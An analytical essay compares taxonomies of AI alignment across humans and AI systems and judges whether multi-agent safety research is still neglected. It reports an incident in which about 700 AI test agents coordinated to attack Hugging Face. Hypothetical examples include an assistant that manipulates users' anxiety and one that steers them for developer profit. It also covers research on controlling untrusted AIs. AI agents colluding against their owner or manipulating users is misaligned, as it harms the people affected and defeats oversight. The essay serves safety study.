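Two friends whose assistants arrange a dinner are in a multi/multi situation, and so are two hostile countries whose AI systems control their missiles. The category doesn't show whether the parties are rivals, whether one is much more powerful, or what they know about each other. These differences can matter more than the number of humans and AI systems. In Anthropic's experimental market, for example, people with the stronger model got better prices. Programs that can read each other's code can also sometimes cooperate when other programs can't.

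Even the single/single case usually involves a third party. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes people's relationships with AI systems as layered, because a system typically has an owner, designer or deployer behind it. That party may want payment even though the system doesn't.

Critch and Krueger's best answer is their research direction on classifying and detecting relationships between AI systems. They wanted researchers to describe these relationships more precisely than as "cooperative" or "competitive". They thought even failure would be informative, because if the relationships between very powerful systems proved too complex to make safe, researchers could advise humanity to build at most one such system. If the relationships proved manageable, the systems might be able to keep each other in check.

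The research direction on relationships between the parties appears under single/multi comprehension, so relationships are a topic within one cell and not a way of dividing the whole subject. Adding them to the taxonomy as three yes-or-no questions, about rivalry, equal power and shared information, would turn four cells into as many as 32. Dividing each of those into comprehension, instruction and control would make up to 96.

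The taxonomy also leaves out people who delegate nothing but suffer the consequences. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) criticises single/single alignment for ignoring harm to third parties and society. The other three cells have the same gap. If all the bakeries' assistants keep the price of bread high, the situation is multi/multi, but the customers still aren't among the stakeholders.

A survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), similarly found that the people the experts considered most vulnerable to AI risks were generally not the ones they held responsible for addressing them. For most risks, the experts placed the main responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. These findings reflect expert opinion, but they suggest that a list of the people who direct AI systems could leave out many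 of those most at risk.

A defender of the four cells could point out that bystanders give no instructions, so they don't create the problem of conflicting instructions that the taxonomy is meant to identify. Research on teaching AI systems to respect unstated norms could also protect people who never use those systems. And human extinction would kill delegators and bystanders alike. This last point is much weaker for smaller harms, where an AI system can benefit its users at other people's expense.

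### Situations or levels of analysis?

Almost every commercial AI system has many users and operates alongside other AI systems. If the cells describe real situations, nearly all of those situations belong in multi/multi.

The four cells make more sense as levels of analysis. In a town full of assistants, the same assistants can raise both a single/single question, such as whether Mara's misreads an invoice, and a multi/multi question, such as whether the bakeries race to pay the mill early, on the same day. Critch used the categories this way in his November 2020 essay, sorting research areas by the simplest social structure to which each applies. Critch and Russell (2023) likewise call for analysis "at many scales of organization simultaneously".

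This reading leaves the taxonomy mostly intact, but it changes the multiplicity thesis. On this reading, the world is already multi/multi, so it doesn't move there from single/single. The thesis would instead predict that multi/multi problems will become more serious once people can direct powerful AI systems effectively. This prediction is easier to believe, but also harder to test.

Some harms come from a process that doesn't belong to anyone in particular, such as Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes. Critch and Russell tell a story about an algorithm that uses public information to predict whether someone will be arrested:

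1. Employers use the algorithm to screen job applicants.
2. Innocent people who resemble past criminals struggle to find work, and some steal to meet their basic needs.
3. Police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people.
4. People discuss the arrests on social media, and the algorithm learns that those arrested are likely to be arrested again.

Each employer and police force delegated only a narrow question, and nobody delegated the feedback cycle that resulted. We could call this multi/single delegation, or multi/multi if each user has a separate copy, but neither label identifies the feedback a regulator would need to stop. The multi/multi label is still useful as a reminder not to look for one faulty system. But if we also put every harm without an obvious owner in that cell, it explains very little about any of them.

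### From numbers to responsibility

Critch's first revision, in November 2020, added categories for research that doesn't include the humans an AI system serves. *Zero/single* research concerns one AI system, and *zero/multi* research concerns several. He put robustness to changing environments in zero/single, along with agent foundations, which studies the basic theory of agents and decisions. He put multi-agent reinforcement learning in zero/multi.

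An AI system without a human isn't a case of delegation. The new categories make sense only as a way of sorting research, which further supports treating the cells as levels of analysis. Critch lists a single/multi category, but none of the ten areas in his table falls into it.

He thought that areas with more complex social structures tended to be more important and neglected. His scores for how much further work would help existential safety average 2 out of 10 for areas with no humans, 4.75 for those with one and 7 for those with several. But the scores are subjective, and there are exceptions. Interpretability, a single/single area that tries to make AI systems understandable, gets 8, the same as his only multi/multi area, accountability in machine learning.

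Critch and Russell's 2023 taxonomy instead sorts harms by who is responsible. It resembles the *fault trees* that safety engineers use, which start from a failure and divide its possible causes until they have covered them all. Here the starting point is that AI technology has caused harm on the scale of a whole society. Five questions then determine the type:

| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example |
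|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility | The 2010 flash crash |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | The advice chatbot that leads friends to leave their jobs |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | An email assistant that learns to make users anxious, because they then accept more of its suggestions |
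| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference | A company that ignores staff complaints about a profitable system that harms users |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation | A delivery drone that someone has altered to carry explosives |

If every answer is yes, the harm is *state weaponisation*. All the examples except the flash crash are hypothetical.

Every large-scale harm fits somewhere in this scheme, but Critch and Russell accept that covering every harm doesn't make a scheme useful. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every harm. Their questions are better because the answers suggest what to do, such as regulating interactions between companies or auditing one company that ignores the damage it causes.

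The scheme has problems of its own. Deciding whether a group is "unified" is much like deciding whether an institution is one stakeholder. The fourth question is also unfair to careful developers. If a company expects a serious risk, takes every reasonable precaution and still causes a disaster it didn't intend, the scheme classifies the disaster as wilful indifference. Adding a question about precautions would fix this.

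Critch and Russell still discuss three of the four cells (single/single, multi/single and multi/multi delegation) but leave out single/multi. They also say that any plan for an AI system to benefit society has to consider at least four players: the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society.

### The four-party account

Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, make a similar group of four the basis of their account of alignment. They include an AI assistant, its user, its developer and society, which contains both users and non-users. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours:

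- itself at the expense of the user or society;
- the developer at the expense of the user or society;
- the user at the expense of society; or
- society at the expense of the user.

These make six forms of misalignment. Two others involve harming the user or society without benefiting anyone, as when an assistant breaks down.

Four parties can favour themselves at each other's expense in twelve ways, so the list leaves out half of them. Gabriel and Keeling discuss two of these. An assistant might favour its user over its developer by keeping valuable data private, which could be bad for business without being unethical. A user might also use an assistant for a purpose other than the assistant's own goal, but Gabriel and Keeling assume that the assistant has no moral standing, so this doesn't wrong it.

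Gabriel and Keeling's account is good at showing who gains from a failure. Suppose an assistant steers travellers to the hotels that pay its developer the highest commission. The four-cell taxonomy classifies this as a single/single failure, while their account identifies it as favouring the developer at the user's expense. They give the real example of technologies that harm users' well-being by maximising their engagement. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) develops this part of the account, arguing that developers may owe users the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour that the law requires in some relationships of trust.

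It is hard to decide what counts as "disproportionately", since an assistant is supposed to favour its user to some extent. Gabriel and Keeling want society to settle this with principles chosen through a fair public process, but much of that work remains. They also acknowledge that society isn't a single group with one set of interests. Because the account includes only one assistant, it doesn't obviously cover the race between the bakeries, where the harm comes from assistants reacting to each other.

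### Measuring misalignment in a population

Critch and Krueger had asked where "not very well aligned" ends and "misaligned" begins. Kierans and colleagues avoid having to draw this line by giving a population a score between 0 and 1. The population can include both people and AI systems, each with a goal in each *problem area*, such as buying food. The misalignment in an area is the average, over all pairs of agents i and j, of

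c_ij × √(w_i × w_j),

where c_ij is the probability that their goals are incompatible and w is how important each agent considers its goal, from 0 to 1.

Kierans and colleagues apply this to a shop's recommendation system. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, the retailer wants to move its stock, and the recommender is designed to maximise the value of each sale:

| Pair | Conflict, c | Weights, w | Result |
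|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.42. For groceries, where all three benefit from a convenient sale, it is only 0.09, and the mean of the two areas is 0.26. Scoring areas separately is clearly better than calling the recommender aligned or misaligned. But Kierans and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the method and did not measure a real shop.

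If every goal has a weight of 1 and different goals always conflict, the score is the probability that two randomly chosen agents have different goals. Mara, Ben and Chloe each prefer a different way of dealing with the mill's invoice, so they score 1. A large population evenly divided between three goals scores about 2/3, because two people chosen at random will agree about a third of the time. With k equally common goals, the score approaches (k − 1)/k as the population grows.

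An average can hide the most serious conflict. Kierans and colleagues also consider a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian, with eight problem areas such as collisions, red lights and speed. With the paper's weights, one car and one pedestrian score only about 0.21 overall, even if their goals conflict completely in every area. They score 0.70 in the area of hitting the pedestrian.

The score also depends on how we count copies. Suppose the shop runs ten copies of its recommender instead of one. Because the copies agree with each other, the score for household goods falls from 0.42 to 0.15, although the customer is no better off.

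### Three cases under four schemes

The table shows how the schemes differ on three real cases: the flash crash, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and the July 2026 attack in which about 700 of OpenAI's test agents targeted Hugging Face. The population scores for Tay and the attack use simple assumptions explained below.

| Case | Four cells | Responsibility | Four parties | Population measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
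| Flash crash, 2010 | Multi/multi | Diffusion of responsibility | Harm to society, possibly to some traders' benefit | No change as prices fall |
| Tay, 2016 | Single/single or multi/single | Bigger or worse than expected, if the harm was large enough | Some users at society's expense | 0.02 |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Single/multi | Depends on what OpenAI expected, and whether the harm was large enough | AI agents at the expense of their user and society | 0.006 |

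The four cells and the responsibility scheme work well for the flash crash, which briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market, because both direct attention away from any single company. The population measure depends on the traders' goals, which presumably stayed the same while their algorithms' behaviour changed, so it doesn't detect the crash. The four-party account can describe the harm but not the interaction that caused it.

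The schemes differ in how they treat the people who taught Tay to make racist comments. Tay was a single/single system manipulated by outsiders if Microsoft was the only stakeholder, but a case of multi/single delegation if its users were also directing it. Gabriel and Keeling cite Tay as an example of a chatbot that wasn't aligned with society's values, and their account doesn't require deciding whether the pranksters were stakeholders. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 users were pranksters whose goal completely conflicted with everyone else's. The population measure would give a score of only 0.02, even if those ten determined what Tay said, because it depends on the number of people and not their influence.

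In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so the four-party list covers harm to OpenAI only in its role as user. Suppose the population is the 700 agents and the two companies, and the agents share a goal that completely conflicts with what both companies want. Only 1,400 of the 246,051 pairs then conflict, giving a score of about 0.006, or nearly perfect alignment. The responsibility scheme may not apply, since an attack on one company isn't necessarily a harm to society. Single/multi is the most useful label for this case because it leads investigators to ask how agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart came to act together.

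## Have the other three cells become less neglected since 2021?

A problem can attract more researchers and still be as neglected as before. Suppose 20 of the 300 people in technical safety research worked on multi/multi delegation in 2022, and 40 of 600 did in 2025. Their number would have doubled, but their share would have stayed at about 7%. If companies had also released many more interacting AI systems in those three years, the problem would need more work than before, and even a growing share might not be enough.

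The answer therefore depends on what we count. Papers, staff, money and official attention can each grow without the others, and the evidence on money is much weaker than the evidence on papers and staff.

### What Critch expected

In November 2020, Critch gave ten research areas subjective scores out of ten for how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020, and forecast their scores for 2030. A higher score means more neglect.

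| Research area | Simplest setting | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changing environments | Zero/single | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | Single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | Single/single | 5 | 4 | 3 |
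| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch expected every area to become less neglected by 2030, but he didn't expect the areas with several humans to catch up. Their average neglect score was 5 in 2020, against 4 for the single/single areas. In his forecast for 2030, the averages are about 3.7 and 2.3, so the gap grows slightly.

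His reasons differ by area. Advertisers have always needed preference learning, so he saw no danger of neglect there. He thought social choice would become more popular as technology companies came under pressure to make decisions that affect whole societies. Accountability had a very small core of technical work. Fairness already attracted many researchers, but he thought few of them were working on the safety of society as a whole.

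Multi-agent reinforcement learning has the lowest neglect forecast of any area outside the single/single case. Critch expected it to grow because agents that learn alongside each other give each other useful practice. He doubted that it would become more "civic-minded" unless arguments like his changed researchers' thinking. A score of 0 in 2030 would therefore mean the area was crowded, but the safety problems could still be unsolved.

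The scores also combine an area's size with how large Critch thinks it should be. He gave human–robot interaction a 4 for 2020 because he wanted the whole of AI research to move towards it, but he would have given it a 3 based on size alone. So counting papers or researchers can't fully test his forecasts.

None of the ten areas is labeled single/multi, so the table offers no starting score for that cell. Companies have since released products in which one customer's orchestrator directs a team of subagents, and many users now encounter this kind of delegation first.

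### Papers from the leading companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, and included papers that appeared on a company's site or whose first author worked there. They then put each of the 80 papers into the category that fitted it best:

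| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Five smaller categories with at least one paper | 11 in total |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

Part of this result fits Critch's forecast well. He expected companies to take up learning from human feedback and interpretability, which account for 50 of the 80 papers.

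The count of zero for multi-agent safety is too low, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. DeepMind had released Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation and other behaviour in groups of agents, but the search missed it partly because the title of its second version contains none of the keywords. DeepMind also has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and some of its work probably bears on safety. When Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the count on a forum, the researcher Arthur Conmy replied that it missed about half of the output of DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. A search with gaps that large could easily miss the few papers in a less active area such as multi-agent safety.

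The zero also depends on how Delaney and colleagues defined their categories. They put debate and iterated amplification under human feedback, although both use several AI systems to help one person. They had no category for AI that serves people who disagree with each other, so their count is not evidence of how much multi/single research exists.

A count of zero papers can also change quickly. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling untrusted AIs, or using an AI system safely even if it works against its developer. A year later, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) listed all three companies among those working on it.

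Delaney and colleagues doubted that multi-agent safety would follow the same path. Companies gain from agents that work well together, but if several companies' systems cause harm by interacting, the public may not know whom to blame, so each company's reputation is at less risk. That uncertainty will make it harder for regulators to write rules. The companies might also have to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns and expose trade secrets.

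These reasons are much stronger for multi/multi than for single/multi delegation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, all belonged to OpenAI. A company that runs a large team of agents has a clear reason to pay for research on controlling them, even if it has little reason to study how they would behave among its rivals' agents.

### Papers in the wider field

Conference papers cover a longer period. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences, safety papers rose from 0.7% of accepted papers in 2021 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were mainly about interpretability and only 45, or 1.9%, were mainly about multi-agent safety. A language model sorted the papers using their titles and abstracts, so the boundaries between topics are rough. The count leaves out preprints, reports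 and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research.

The three conferences accepted only 66 safety papers from 2019 to 2021, so most of the 45 multi-agent papers are probably more recent. But their number could have grown without any rise in their share of safety papers. If that share had always been 1.9%, the growth of safety research as a whole would have taken the count from about one in those three years to about 19 in 2026 alone.

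Measured growth in safety research also depends on what counts as safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* uses a much broader definition and finds 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. These make up 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. American output grew by 66% over the period and Chinese output by 365%. The conference count and this one give very different sizes for the field, but both show it growing, so a few more papers on multi/multi delegation each year wouldn't be enough to raise that topic's share.

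### People

The best estimates of staffing come from Arb Research, whose third annual review covers the year to the end of November 2025. The review has a new section called "Multi-agent first", with six research agendas. The estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time on an agenda count as one.

| Agenda | Aim | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | Fit AI systems into people's best practices and institutions | 5 |
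| Aligning to the social contract | Give AI systems civic rules that people with different values could accept | 5–10 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Predict how groups of AI systems will behave | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Test and audit groups of AI systems | 10–15 |
| Aligned to who? | Take account of differences between people, cultures and communities | 5–15 |
| Aligning what? | Align institutions, markets and cultures as well as individual AI systems | 5–10 |

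The six agendas have 40 to 65 staff in total. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety that year, so the six agendas would have between 7% and 11% of the staff. The two agendas explicitly about multiple AI systems have 20 to 25, or about 4%.

Both parts of this calculation are uncertain. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and wasn't expert in most of them. Several people, including Critch, who is listed under three of the six agendas, appear more than once, so the estimates may count some of their time more than once. A reader found that several papers listed in a different section had invented titles, which a language model had probably produced.

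The figure of 600 may be too low. It comes from a list of organisations, and a reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought dozens were missing. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment alone, which includes companies' ordinary training to improve their models' behaviour. It also estimates that at least 100 people work on each of two kinds of testing. If we add only these three groups to the six agendas, the multi-agent share is already below 9%.

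Counting publications instead of staff gives a similar answer. Arb Research lists 62 papers and posts under the six agendas, just under 8% of the about 800 links in the whole review. At least three appear under two of the agendas. The two measures aren't independent, since the same reviewers chose the papers and estimated the staff numbers.

We would need an estimate for an earlier year to know whether the share has risen. Technical safety research had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022, half as many as in 2025, so the six agendas' share has grown only if they had fewer than 20 people in 2022, using the low estimate for 2025, or fewer than about 33, using the high one. This is quite possible, but Arb Research began its reviews only in 2023 and changes its categories each year, so a new heading may partly reflect a new way of sorting old work. Some of the papers under these agendas predate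 the period under review, and Critch had been working on such problems for years.

The review has no separate agenda for one person directing a team of agents. Some of the work on tools applies to this case, including a paper on the safety risks of systems that coordinate several language models. Researchers who work on ordinary monitoring or on controlling untrusted AIs may also contribute to single/multi safety without appearing in this section. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to the single/multi cell.

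### Money

Arb Research names the funders of each agenda but doesn't add up what they spend. Google DeepMind funds four of the six agendas, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that supports research on multi-agent safety, funds three. OpenAI and the British government's research agency ARIA support the agenda on aligning AI to context. The six agendas therefore don't all depend on one donor, but their total budget could still be small.

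Company support also goes beyond grants. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind were on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board. They took this as a sign that the companies' leaders were more interested in the subject than their publications suggested. However, a board seat requires very little from a company, and neither had to move researchers to the subject.

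Funding calls for the whole field have been much larger than any sum that can be traced to these cells. Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of safety research, offered $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety. Funders rarely split money evenly, so the total doesn't show how much any one area received.

A field with few papers can still have a large budget. Only 2 of the 80 company papers were about safety by design, which aims to build AI systems that are safer from the start. Yet ARIA committed £59 million to a programme of this kind, which seeks mathematical guarantees of safety. Someone outside the companies could similarly be spending heavily on multi-agent safety. Without totals for 2021 and 2026, we can't use spending to judge whether neglect has decreased or increased.

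### Official attention

Governments and standards bodies have started to treat groups of AI agents as a separate source of risk. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, published in July 2026, has a section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents lists "Multi-Agent Stability" among its ten principles, alongside more familiar ones such as human oversight and minimal permissions for agents.

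A principle can help people agree that a problem deserves work, but it isn't a method for solving the problem. Critch argued that governments find it easier to demand something once researchers have shown it is possible. If he is right, official documents will require very little in this area until better techniques exist.

In an analysis of laws and other governance documents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative also lists multi-agent risks among the risks that the documents cover less well, together with the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power. It suggests that policymakers may be slower to cover subjects that are new or have no established technical or legal framework. Multi-agent risks do have their own group in the Initiative's separate risk database, which *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes as containing more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted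 into 24 groups.

Research agendas have moved faster. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) added a 2024 agenda by Anwar and colleagues, which sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions about making language models safe, including safety failures involving several agents. This is a real change from the five earlier agendas, in which interaction between AI systems was never the main subject. But an agenda is only a plan for research, and researchers may not follow it.

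### More capable teams and safer teams

Much of the recent research on AI agents aims to help teams finish more tasks, which companies have an obvious reason to fund. Counting it as safety research would make the single/multi cell look far less neglected than it is.

The two kinds of work overlap. If Mara's assistants learn to share the bakery's cash, they get more done and stop overdrawing her account. Clearer roles may also prevent accidents in which an agent takes a dangerous step because it wrongly thinks another has approved it. But better coordination can make a team more dangerous if its members pursue something the owner doesn't want. A reliable way to share files and divide up work would have helped the agents that attacked Hugging Face as much as it would help agents building a company's website.

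Critch made a similar point about multi-agent reinforcement learning. He thought the most useful projects would get separately trained agents to cooperate while competing at a task, because this could prevent destructive conflicts. But machines that cooperate quickly and well with each other might gradually leave people out. So even research on cooperation has to test how that cooperation affects people.

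*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) is a clear example of single/multi work on safety. It offers guidance to organisations that control every agent in a system, and warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. It describes six main ways such systems can fail and helps organisations look for them before deployment. This is useful but covers only the early stages of managing risk, when an organisation identifies and analyses what might go wrong.

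A future count can separate safety work from performance work with one test. Suppose a method made a team of agents less likely to harm its owner or other people but didn't help the team finish more tasks. If the researchers would still regard the method as a success, they are doing safety work. Some papers will pass this test and also improve performance, so they should count under both headings.

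### The change in each cell

All three cells receive more research than they did in 2021. It is much less certain that they receive a larger share of safety research, or that the work has kept up with the growing use of AI agents.

| Cell | More safety work than in 2021? | Larger share of safety research? | Less neglected relative to need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/multi | Yes (high confidence) | Probably (low confidence) | Probably not (low to moderate confidence) |
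| Multi/single | Yes (high confidence) | Unclear | Perhaps slightly (low confidence) |
| Multi/multi | Yes (high confidence) | Perhaps slightly (low confidence) | Probably not (moderate confidence) |

The single/multi cell has probably changed the most. Critch's table had no research area for it, but by 2026 researchers had classified the ways agent teams fail, written guidance for the organisations that run them and investigated a serious incident. The need has also grown, because far more people now use systems that direct other systems. OpenAI's failure to keep its own test agents apart suggests that practice has fallen behind, though one incident is weak evidence about the whole industry. Companies have good reason to improve because they will usually be blamed when their own agents misbehave, so this cell seems the most likely to become less neglected without outside funding.

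*Multi/single.* Researchers have shown how ordinary training hides disagreement between raters, and have tested assistants that serve several users. The two agendas in Arb Research's review that best fit this cell, on the social contract and on whom to align AI with, have 10 to 25 full-time equivalents between them. Neither of the paper counts has a category for people who disagree, and the conference count classes fairness research as outside safety, so the cell's share could have risen or fallen a good deal without either count showing it. Products with several users give companies a reason to work on permissions and conflicting instructions, but not necessarily on whether everyone affected would consider the result fair.

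Multi/multi work is better organised than it was in 2021. It has a dedicated foundation, research agendas and its own heading in a review of the field. It is still small, with about 4% of technical safety staff by the estimates above and roughly 2% of safety papers at the three conferences, and both figures include some work on systems with a single owner. Companies have the weakest reasons to pay for research in this cell, as Critch expected in 2020 and Delaney and colleagues found in 2024. A new count of company papers from August 2024 onwards would be a good test of whether the cell is still neglected. If several leading companies had published regularly on how their agents behave among other companies' agents, the case that it is still neglected would be much weaker.
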